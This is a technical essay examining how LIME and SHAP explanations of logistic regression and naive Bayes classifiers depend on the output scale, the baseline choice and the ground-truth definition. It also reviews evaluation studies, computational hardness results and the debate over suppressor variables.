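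Users are also supposed to read the scores as changes in probability. In an example from LIME's README, a classifier gives a document a 58% probability of being in the class "atheism", and two of its words have scores of 0.14 and 0.11. Removing both words should therefore lower the probability to 0.58 − 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.33 (the README has 0.31, an arithmetic slip). If the classifier were a logistic regression and each score were exactly right for removing that word alone, removing both would give 0.34. The difference between 0.33 and 0.34 is small because the logistic curve is almost straight near a probability of 0.5.

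KernelSHAP accepts any function, but some libraries lead users to explain probabilities. InterpretML, which includes KernelSHAP, calls for the model's probability function for classification, and Alibi offers the logit link only as an option.

SHAP's explainer for linear models explains log-odds rather than probabilities. In the tutorial *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a feature's score is its weight times its difference from the mean, which is its centred contribution to the log-odds. This explainer and a SHAP explainer that uses probabilities can therefore rank the features of the same logistic regression differently, even if both are correct.

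### How the curve makes features interact

For example, an instance might differ in three features from a single baseline with log-odds of 3. Features A and B each add 2 to the log-odds, and C subtracts 1.9. Together they raise the log-odds to 5.1 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.994.

On the log-odds scale, the Shapley values are simply +2, +2 and −1.9. On the probability scale, a feature's effect depends on which other features have already arrived:

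| Features already present | Effect of A | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.041 | −0.202 |
| B only | +0.006 | −0.036 |
| C only | +0.207 | – |
| A only | – | −0.036 |
| Both others | +0.037 | −0.005 |

From the baseline, A can raise the probability only slightly, but C can lower it to the steep part of the curve. If C comes first, A has a much larger effect because it reverses most of that drop. Averaged over all orderings of the features, the Shapley values are +0.061 for A, +0.061 for B and −0.081 for C. C therefore has the largest effect on the probability, even though it has the smallest effect on the log-odds.

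The result depends on the baseline. With the same three contributions and a baseline at log-odds 0, the Shapley values are +0.332, +0.332 and −0.272, so C is again the weakest.

Two positive effects can also reinforce each other. Starting from log-odds of −3, adding 2 raises the probability by 0.22, and adding another 2 raises it by 0.46. The curve gets steeper until the probability reaches 0.5, then flattens out.

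Explaining the probability also changes LIME's scores, but in a different way. Suppose the three features are categorical with two categories each, and the baseline has the category that the instance lacks. On the log-odds, LIME returns 2, 2 and −1.9, however common the categories are. On the probability, with the default kernel width and enough rows, it returns +0.072, +0.072 and −0.056 if half the training data shares the instance's category on each feature, and +0.065, +0.065 and −0.127 if only a fifth does. The third feature's score is therefore the smallest in size in the first dataset, as it is on the log-odds, but the largest in the second, although the model and the instance are the same.

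Plain gradients avoid this problem, as in the OpenXAI benchmark, because the curve multiplies every feature's slope by the same factor at any one point. LIME and SHAP change the features by larger amounts, and the curve's steepness varies over those changes.

### What a single baseline preserves

In the example, C moved from last to first only in the ranking by absolute value. From most positive to most negative, the order is still A and B, then C. This signed order always stays the same with a single baseline, a setup that Sarpong and Commey call the single-reference value function.

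To see why, let c_i be the amount that feature i adds to the baseline's log-odds. Subtracting one Shapley formula from another gives

φ_i − φ_j = Σ_S (s! (d − s − 2)! / (d − 1)!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}))

where the sum runs over all subsets S that contain neither i nor j, and s is the size of S. The two values in the last bracket come from the same point on the curve, except that one includes c_i and the other c_j. The curve always rises, so if c_i is larger than c_j, every bracket is positive, and so is the difference between the two scores.

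Each score also keeps its sign, because adding a feature with a positive c_i always raises the probability. Two features that both raise the prediction, or both lower it, therefore keep their order by absolute value. Only two features with opposite signs can switch places, as A and C did. Because of such a switch, a perfectly accurate explanation of the probability could score lower on a test that ranks features by absolute value, as the log-odds tests did.

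The argument applies to naive Bayes too, with each c_i being the difference between two log likelihood ratios.

### Why many baselines can reverse everything

With many background rows, a feature's marginal Shapley value is the average of the values computed with each row as the only baseline. For any one baseline, switching from log-odds to probabilities preserves the order of the features' contributions, but that order can differ between baselines. Every unit of contribution counts equally on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale a unit counts for more in rows where the curve is steep. A feature with very large effects in a few flat regions can therefore fall below one with modest effects in many steep regions in the probability ranking.

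A demonstration in the package's documentation, SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, shows the reversal. The made-up model adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The background data are 500 rows of standard normal values, of which about half exceed the first threshold and 6% the second. The instance is 0 on both features, so it gets neither bonus:

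| Scale | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.506 | −6 |
| Probability | −0.113 | −0.027 |

B is twelve times as important as A on the log-odds scale but about a quarter as important on the probability scale. Both scores are negative, so their signed order changes too. In the few rows where B applies, its 100 units of log-odds can raise the probability by at most 0.5. The model is the same as a logistic regression on two 0/1 columns with weights of 1 and 100, although it looks artificial.

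Even the sign of a score can change. Suppose a model has one feature, the instance has log-odds of 1.5, and the two background rows have log-odds of 0 and 4:

| What SHAP explains | Background | Instance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability | 0.741 | 0.818 | +0.077 |
| Probability, with the logit link | 1.05 | 1.5 | +0.45 |

The instance is below average in log-odds but above average in probability, and a user who sees only one of these scores cannot know this.

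### What the logit link measures

With the logit link, KernelSHAP still averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds, so its explanation matches the log-odds explanation only when there is nothing to average, as with a single background row. In the example with A, B and C, the logit link would return exactly +2, +2 and −1.9.

Averaging probabilities before converting to log-odds has a good justification. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, ask how much each part of a loan applicant's record changes the log-odds of default. If only part of the record is known, the applicant's risk is the average default probability among people who share that part. Averaging their log-odds gives a different number, which does not measure that risk. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that Shapley values correctly divide the change in log-odds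 among the parts of the record if three conditions hold: the model's probabilities are the true ones, the absent features follow their distribution given the known ones, and the averaging is done on the probability scale.

For naive Bayes, Shapley values computed with conditional averaging and a logit link equal the raw contributions. Under the classifier's own assumptions, an unknown feature contributes nothing, so the log-odds given only the features in S are the log prior ratio plus the log likelihood ratios of those features. Adding feature j always adds its own log likelihood ratio, so its Shapley value is its weight of evidence, with nothing subtracted. The ground truth that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used for naive Bayes is therefore also a Shapley value of this kind.

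KernelSHAP's logit link does not compute this version, because it fills in absent features independently of the known ones. In the earlier example of two symptoms, each nine times as common in sick people as in healthy ones, the patient has the first symptom but not the second. The weights of evidence are 2.20 and −2.20, but KernelSHAP with the logit link would return 1.07 and −1.07.

The logit link can also fail on extreme predictions. In double-precision arithmetic, a probability with log-odds above about 37 rounds to exactly 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Naive Bayes can easily reach such values on a table with many features. A function that returns the log-odds without first computing a probability avoids the problem.

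### How hard the exact values are to compute

The log-odds scale also has a computational advantage. Van den Broeck and colleagues studied how the time needed to compute exact SHAP values grows with the number of features, for features with finitely many possible values. They used the conditional value function, which equals the marginal one when features are independent.

Their main theorem states that, for independent features, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output, up to a polynomial factor. The average is easy to get from the SHAP values, which add up to the instance's output minus the average. For the other direction, they set up a system of linear equations from a few averages taken under slightly shifted feature probabilities. Solving it gives the sums over all subsets of each size that Shapley's formula needs.

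The average of a linear function is its value at the feature means, and the average of a sum of curved terms is the sum of their averages. The log-odds of both classifiers therefore have simple, exact SHAP values.

The average probability of a logistic regression has no such shortcut. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof uses number partitioning, which asks whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. The connection is easiest to see with very large weights, which turn the S-shaped curve into a step. The average probability is then the share of input combinations whose weights add up to more than some threshold. Comparing these counts at neighbouring thresholds would give the number of equal splits.

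| Function to explain | Distribution of the data | Exact SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | Independent features | Polynomial time |
| Probability from logistic regression | Independent features | #P-hard |
| Probability from naive Bayes | Independent features | #P-hard |
| Value of a single variable | Naive Bayes | NP-hard |
| Value of a single variable | Rows of a dataset | #P-hard |

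In the last two cases, the function uses only one variable, so the difficulty comes entirely from the dependence between features. These two results don't apply to KernelSHAP's marginal version, which assigns the entire attribution to that variable. In the hardness proof for data with a naive Bayes distribution, the function being explained is the class variable itself, which counts as one of the features.

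KernelSHAP can still be accurate on probabilities, because the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, and a random sample of 2,500 input combinations estimates an average probability with a standard error of at most 0.01, regardless of the number of features.

On the log-odds scale, one subtraction per feature gives the exact scores, which can serve as a ground truth. That subtraction doesn't work on the probability scale, and a table with 50 features has about 10^15 subsets, too many to evaluate, so a researcher would probably have to compare KernelSHAP with another estimate. KernelSHAP's scores also depend on which subsets it samples there, because a linear model no longer fits the values v(S) exactly.

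### Experiments on both scales

Two experiments from 2026 compare explanations on different scales, but both use text, and neither has known true effects like those of a logistic regression.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranks the tokens (words or word pieces) in a prompt by their influence on one output token. That influence can be measured on the output token's raw score (the logit), its probability or its log-probability. When only this choice varied, the Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.62 for logit and probability, 0.57 for logit and log-probability, and 0.47 for probability and log-probability. The five top-ranked tokens overlapped by 43% to 60%.

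The lowest of these correlations is surprising. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, a single positive number, so gradients taken at the prompt alone would give identical rankings. A method that averages gradients over several inputs could give different rankings, because the multiplier varies between inputs. The correlations are good evidence that the choice of output matters in practice, but they don't carry over to two-class logistic regression, where all plain gradients give the same ranking.

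*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies KernelSHAP with a logit link to models that read a text and return a probability for each possible decision. In one example, a medical triage note contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The sign seems to matter little on the probability scale, even though it supplied more than a third of the log-odds. The study recommends the logit link because it needs no extra model runs and, in the study's tests, was necessary for detecting how signs work together or duplicate one another.

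### Which scale people can use

The case against log-odds is that people find them hard to work with. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks are 0.10 and 0.25. A one-unit increase in a feature adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's risk rises to 0.36 and Bob's to 0.63. The log-odds explanation is the same for both, but only Bob crosses the 0.5 threshold into the high-risk group.

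Dervovic and colleagues tested the difficulty on AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of 36. Each scenario showed an input with two features, along with the coefficients and outputs of two models, a logistic regression and a linearised version of it. Participants had to predict the direction and then the size of the change in each output when one feature changed, choosing the size from about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

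Participants answered questions about direction somewhat better with the linearised model than with the logistic regression (the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 3 to 16 percentage points), and questions about size much better (23 to 50 points). With the logistic regression, few answers about size were correct, and the most common was "don't know". Most participants found neither model easier to use, and only one chose the logistic regression.

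The study probably overstates the difficulty, because Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell participants what kind of models they were looking at, to avoid influencing them. Someone who assumes that a coefficient times a change gives the change in output will be right about the linearised model and wrong about the logistic one. The results show that skilled people can't reliably infer the curve from three practice scenarios, but they don't show how well the same people would do with the formula or a calculator. The study also tested weights, not LIME or SHAP scores.

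The linearised model is meant to combine the advantages of both scales. It replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line, 0.5 + log-odds / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1. Between these limits, each feature adds a fixed amount to the predicted risk. On eight groups of credit and bankruptcy data, linearising a logistic regression made practically no difference to how well it ranked cases by risk. However, every risk below 7% becomes 0 and every risk above 93% becomes 1. With more complex additive models, this affected about 80% of the predictions on one lender's data. In the example with A, B and C, the baseline and the instance would both have a risk of 1, so there would be no difference to explain.

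According to the SHAP documentation that demonstrates squashing, users should choose log-odds if they care about evidence and probabilities if they care about percentage points. Going from 98% to 99.99% changes the log-odds thirteen times as much as going from 50% to 60%, but changes the probability only a fifth as much. An insurer who sets premiums in proportion to risk needs to compare changes in probability.

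Log-odds are better than probabilities for comparing people. Lemaire and Clérot proved that raw contributions and Shapley values for naive Bayes differ by a fixed shift, but this holds only on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the same feature value can get different scores for two people because their other features differ.

Many decisions depend only on whether a prediction is above a cut-off, so they are the same whether the prediction is expressed as a probability or as log-odds. A lender who rejects every applicant with a default risk above 20% also rejects everyone with log-odds above −1.39. The contributions to the log-odds add up to the applicant's exact distance from that cut-off, so they show which features could have changed the decision, even if neither the lender nor the applicant thinks in log-odds.

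## What a pass or a failure on a simple classifier can show

People rarely need LIME or SHAP to explain a logistic regression. Researchers test the explainers on this simple model hoping to learn how they behave on models whose feature contributions can't be read directly. They usually reason that an explainer that fails on a simple model is unlikely to work on a complex one, but that an explainer that passes may still fail on a complex one.

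### From simple models to complex ones

A failure on a simple classifier is the strongest evidence against an explainer when the classifier is additive. LIME and SHAP return one score per feature, and the log-odds of logistic regression and naive Bayes are a sum of one term per feature. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested the explainers on such additive functions, as Carmichael and Scheirer did in part, so nobody can blame a bad result on a model too complicated to describe with one score per feature.

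LIME and KernelSHAP work only from a model's outputs. If a neural network computed the same function as a logistic regression, they would give both models the same scores, with the same errors. So if they fail on logistic regression, they also fail on some complex models, though this doesn't show how many.

Whether a failure carries over to other models depends on its cause. In the earlier example, LIME's default bins give the values 0.68 and 3.00 the same score. This fault carries over because the bins would do the same for any model. The ties that one-hot columns create in the raw contributions are part of the ground truth and have no bearing on how LIME or SHAP would explain a neural network.

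A pass proves less because an additive function tests only part of an explainer. Take the instance (1, 1) and a single background row (0, 0), and score each feature by three different rules:

| Rule | Each feature's score for x_1 + x_2 | Each feature's score for x_1 × x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to the background row | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the feature from the instance | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ |

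All three rules give the same scores for the sum. For the product, only the Shapley values add up to the change in the output, which is 1. A test on logistic regression could not distinguish a correct implementation of Shapley's formula from either shortcut. Carmichael and Scheirer's results on interactions showed that a method that is accurate on additive functions can be inaccurate on others.

### When a low score is an error

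The main objection to the argument from failure is that a low score may reflect a different definition of a feature's effect. In the heart disease example, exact SHAP values had a rank correlation of −1 with the raw contributions. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

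This doesn't make explainers untestable. KernelSHAP is meant to estimate the Shapley values of a particular function against particular background data, and a wrong estimate of those is an error by anyone's standard. Before holding a low score against an explainer, a tester needs to settle:

- which quantity counts as the effect (a slope, a raw contribution or a centred contribution)
- whether the explainer receives log-odds or probabilities
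- which background data it uses, and how it fills in absent features
- its settings, such as the number of bins and the limit on features
- how the measure of agreement treats signs and ties.

Running the exact formula through the same scoring code also helps. If exact centred contributions correlate at 0.4 with the chosen ground truth, a perfect SHAP explanation will too. LPI, which should have scored 1 on standardised numerical columns, could have been such a control in the log-odds tests.

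A feature with a weight of zero requires fewer of these decisions because its slope, raw contribution and centred contribution are all zero, on either scale and against any background data. If an explainer that fills in features independently gives it a score clearly different from zero, there is an error in the explainer or its software. This is a weak test, since an explainer can identify the unused features and still misjudge all the others.

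### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) explains in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that, in most tests on black boxes, when an explanation scores badly, the tester often can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

One of Akhavan Rahnama's examples is a neural network that identifies a bird in a photograph. LIME highlights the bird's body, but the network still predicts a bird after the tester removes those pixels. A deletion test would count this against LIME. Akhavan Rahnama attributes the result to the network, which he considers unreliable on such altered images. But the network may instead recognise birds by the background, in which case LIME was wrong and the test was right. The tester can't tell which explanation is correct without knowing which parts of the image the network uses.

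Other tests have the same weakness. Retraining the network on the altered images makes its predictions for them more reliable, but it also produces a different network. Comparing explanations before and after randomising a network's parameters assumes that the randomising destroys what the network has learned, which isn't always true. If people judge the explanations, they may reject an accurate one because the model reaches its predictions differently from how they would.

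Akhavan Rahnama argues that taking ground truth from transparent models is the only approach that avoids the problem. The contributions come from the fitted model itself, even if it predicts badly. He cautions that success on a transparent model doesn't guarantee success on a black box, and that each class of model needs its own definition of the ground truth.

Transparent models remove one suspect, the classifier, but they leave the choice of ground truth and the test's own code. Akhavan Rahnama shows how much the first can matter with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 rows, whose labels depend on 2x_0 − x_1. He compares four sets of reference scores for this one model:

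- the slopes of the labelling formula
- the model's weights
- the change in the output when a feature is set to its average
- the raw contributions.

The first two are the same for every row and the other two vary, so no explainer could match all four. He prefers the raw contributions because they differ between rows and reflect the model's decision boundary. But centred contributions also differ between rows, so this argument doesn't settle which baseline to use.

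The code can be just as misleading. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that LIME's regression mode, which is needed to explain log-odds, stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs, and that the obvious one to use is the reversed copy. A tester who used it would wrongly conclude from signed scores that LIME reverses every effect, but would not notice the problem when comparing absolute values. Selbæk and Hammer now check for this mistake by running LIME on a model whose output is known to increase with one feature and confirming that the feature's coefficient is positive.

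### Ground truth from the data generator

Researchers often test explainers on complex models with synthetic data, where a known formula provides the ground truth. They generate rows, label them with the formula, train a black box on them and compare the explanations of its predictions with the formula. XAI-Bench, for instance, draws features from a multivariate normal distribution and calculates the target with a linear, curved additive or step-like function. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses XAI-Bench to test LIME and SHAP on a neural network for tabular data.

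As the OpenXAI example of correlated features showed, the model may not have learned the formula, so the blame problem returns here.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested a new explanation method alongside LIME and SHAP on three tasks of this kind. Each had 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes, and each label was the class with the highest score under a known formula. The explainers worked on neural networks trained on these data, with a version of SHAP made for neural networks instead of KernelSHAP. These are the average Spearman correlations with the ground truth:

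| Task | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scores | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Curved scores with some interactions | 0.358 | 0.511 |
| Mostly interactions | 0.230 | 0.466 |

LIME is ahead on the linear task and far behind on the other two, which suggests that a ranking of explainers on simple functions may not hold for complex ones. The individual scores are harder to interpret because 15 of the 20 features in the linear task have no effect and tie at zero in the ground truth. An explainer that ranked the other five perfectly, but gave the 15 tiny unequal scores, would have a correlation of only 0.76. LIME's 0.696 is close to that limit.

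Katakam left out misclassified rows because the network may have used other features to classify them. But a network can also predict the right class from the wrong features.

A more basic problem is that this ground truth can't be recovered from the labels. Katakam's formula for the linear task multiplies a feature's weight for one class by the feature's distance from its mean, but the label depends only on which class scores highest. If a feature had a weight of 1.5 in all three classes, it would never affect the label, yet the ground truth would give it full credit. A network couldn't learn that credit from the data, and an explainer shouldn't report it.

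In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) generate the data but take the ground truth from the trained model, so that the model's own errors are not counted against the explainer. They distinguish the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction, and test only whether explanations recover the latter.

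For tabular data, they trained a neural network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They then lowered one feature by a single step and recorded the change in the network's output. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the gradient averaged 0.980, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

A change over so small a step is almost a slope, so the gradient's near-perfect score follows from the definition, as it did in OpenXAI. KernelSHAP replaced absent features with zero, so it measured the effect of moving features from zero all the way to their actual values. The version of LIME in this test did the same, unlike tabular LIME, which uses bins or draws new values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have a sound way of protecting the test from a badly trained model, but their results reflect the difference between sensitivities and contributions more than errors in the explainers.

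### Judging explanations by their predictions

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that needs no true scores. They reason that a good explanation should contain enough information to reproduce the model's output.

An *induced predictor* uses SHAP or LIME explanations to estimate the model's output for new rows. For SHAP, each feature's scores are plotted against its values and averaged in 20 bins, and the averages are connected to form a curve. LIME gives slopes, so each slope is first multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean to get a contribution. The curves are then centred, and the predictor adds their values for a new row to a constant. Its quality is its R² against the model on rows not used for the explanation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

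They ran the test on 13 real datasets with random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines, explaining probabilities in the classification tasks. Besides LIME and SHAP, they included PDP and ALE (accumulated local effects, which adds up the changes in the output over small steps in a feature):

| Explanation | R² | R² after refitting | R² with shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
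| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The refitted version multiplies each curve by the constant that best fits it to the model. LIME gains most, so much of its deficit comes from the size of its scores. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the ridge penalty, which shrinks LIME's coefficients. For the last column, they shuffled each curve's values so that the effects no longer matched the feature values, and every method became worse than useless.

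SHAP's lead over PDP depends on correlated features. SHAP was 0.096 ahead on the real data but 0.005 behind on five synthetic datasets with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible additive summary of any model, so SHAP could not improve on it.

None of the tested models was a logistic regression or naive Bayes classifier, but the test would remove one source of disagreement for those classifiers. Raw and centred contributions to the log-odds differ only by a constant for each feature, which the test removes by centring the curves. Both would get an R² of 1, apart from small errors due to the bins, so a user wouldn't have to decide whether to measure a patient's age, for example, from zero or from the average.

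The test averages the scores of many people, so opposite errors in individual explanations can cancel out. It also adds up the curves, so even a perfect explanation scores below 1 on a model with interactions, such as a logistic regression whose output is a probability.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether their measure can detect a bad explanation. They added noise to explanations or shuffled them, and the measure rated the intact version better 96.7% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, an established measure, did so 98.0% of the time. Infidelity, which checks whether an explanation's scores predict the effect of small random changes, rated the shuffled version better in about two thirds of cases. Two measures that favour explanations concentrated on a few features usually rated the damaged ones better.

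### Effects in the model and effects in the world

Many users want to know whether high blood pressure, for example, is connected with a disease, not just whether an explanation describes the model. An explanation can accurately describe even a perfectly fitted logistic regression and still be wrong about that connection.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features. The label z is −1 or 1, and the features are x_1 = z + η and x_2 = η, where η is noise unrelated to the label. A classifier that used only x_2 would do no better than guessing. But x_1 − x_2 equals z, so the best classifier gives the features weights of 1 and −1. A feature like x_2, which improves predictions only by removing noise from another feature, is called a *suppressor variable*.

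In a more realistic version, the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the true log-odds are about 6.9x_1 − 7.0x_2. The weight of the suppressor, x_2, is slightly larger in magnitude than that of x_1, the only feature related to the label.

On the same data, naive Bayes would evaluate each feature separately. Because x_2 has the same distribution in both classes, its contribution would always be zero. An explainer should therefore give x_2 no credit under naive Bayes and a great deal under logistic regression. Naive Bayes would classify about 87% of cases correctly, compared with 97% for logistic regression.

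Wilming and colleagues derive that, for the best linear classifier, the marginal SHAP value of x_2 is the feature's weight times its value, and that LIME also gives x_2 a nonzero score. Both scores are right by the standard of the fitted model, but Wilming and colleagues regard them as misleading because they propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label.

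Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this proposal into a formal requirement, the *statistical association property*. They argue that users need this property to check models, make scientific discoveries and choose interventions. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that rise. A doctor who saw a large score for age might wrongly conclude that older people are more at risk.

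Logistic regression is a simple model with weights that are easy to read, but the weights don't show whether a feature carries information about the label or only removes noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses an example to make this point about linear weights.

The warning is correct, but it is about how people interpret the scores. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if its age column were corrupted needs to learn that the model relies on age. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguished a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. No explainer can satisfy both definitions of importance when the model uses a suppressor, so whoever designs a test has to choose one.

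The difference also matters for interventions. In the first example, changing the x_2 entry in the table while leaving x_1 alone changes the model's output. Changing the noise would change x_1 and x_2 equally, so the output would stay the same. LIME and marginal SHAP measure the effect of changing the table entry.

Requiring each feature to be related to the label on its own also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is related to the label, so neither could get credit, although together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention finding unknown interactions between genes as a use for explanations. Logistic regression without interaction terms can't learn the coin rule, but a more complex model can.

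The Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, does give the suppressor a score of zero, so it passes the suppressor test. But if an unused feature is correlated with a used one, it also varies with the output, so Pattern gives it a nonzero score and fails the zero-weight test.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

SHAP with a conditional value function does the same. Suppose the log-odds are simply x_1, and a second feature x_2 has a weight of zero. Both features have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. Knowing x_2 then changes the expected value of x_1 to 0.8x_2, so the value function is

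v(neither) = 0, v(x_1) = x_1, v(x_2) = 0.8x_2, v(both) = x_1

If x_2 arrives first, it changes the expected output by 0.8x_2. If it arrives second, it changes nothing. The average is

φ_2 = 0.4x_2, and therefore φ_1 = x_1 − 0.4x_2

For someone with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 2, the conditional scores are −0.8 and +0.8. The marginal scores are both zero.

The argument for calling this an error is that the model would give this person the same output whatever the value of x_2, so the score of 0.8 describes something other than the model's calculation. An auditor who asks whether a lender's model uses gender would get the wrong answer if gender were merely correlated with income. Wilming and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues (2020), who argue for marginal values on similar grounds.

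The conditional score, however, correctly measures how much learning x_2 changes the expected output, without running the model on improbable combinations of features. A weight of zero can also be an accident of fitting. If two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. A researcher looking for signs of a disease would want to know about both, which is consistent with the advantage Chen and colleagues found for conditional values in their search for genes.

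Conditional values don't solve the suppressor problem, however. In the example from Wilming and colleagues, x_2 alone carries no information about the label, so it gets no credit when it is added first, but it gets some when it is added after x_1 because it helps remove the noise. Its average credit over the two orders is generally not zero and also depends on the value of x_1.

The choice between marginal and conditional scores would hardly change the result of the induced-predictor test. In the example with a weight of zero, averaging the conditional scores at each feature value gives the curves 0.68x_1 and 0.4x_2. Their sum has an R² of 0.94 against the model, even though the model ignores one of the features. For two such features, the R² never falls below 0.9375, whatever their correlation. Selbæk and Hammer similarly found that, on real data, the average R² of a marginal and a conditional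 version of SHAP for tree models differed by only 0.0004.

In a test of how well SHAP recovers the feature effects in a fitted logistic regression, a nonzero conditional SHAP value for a zero-weight feature is an error, and the tester should use marginal SHAP values from the start. The same value is correct if a user chose conditional SHAP to learn how the features are statistically related to one another and to the output, and the fitted weights are then the wrong ground truth.
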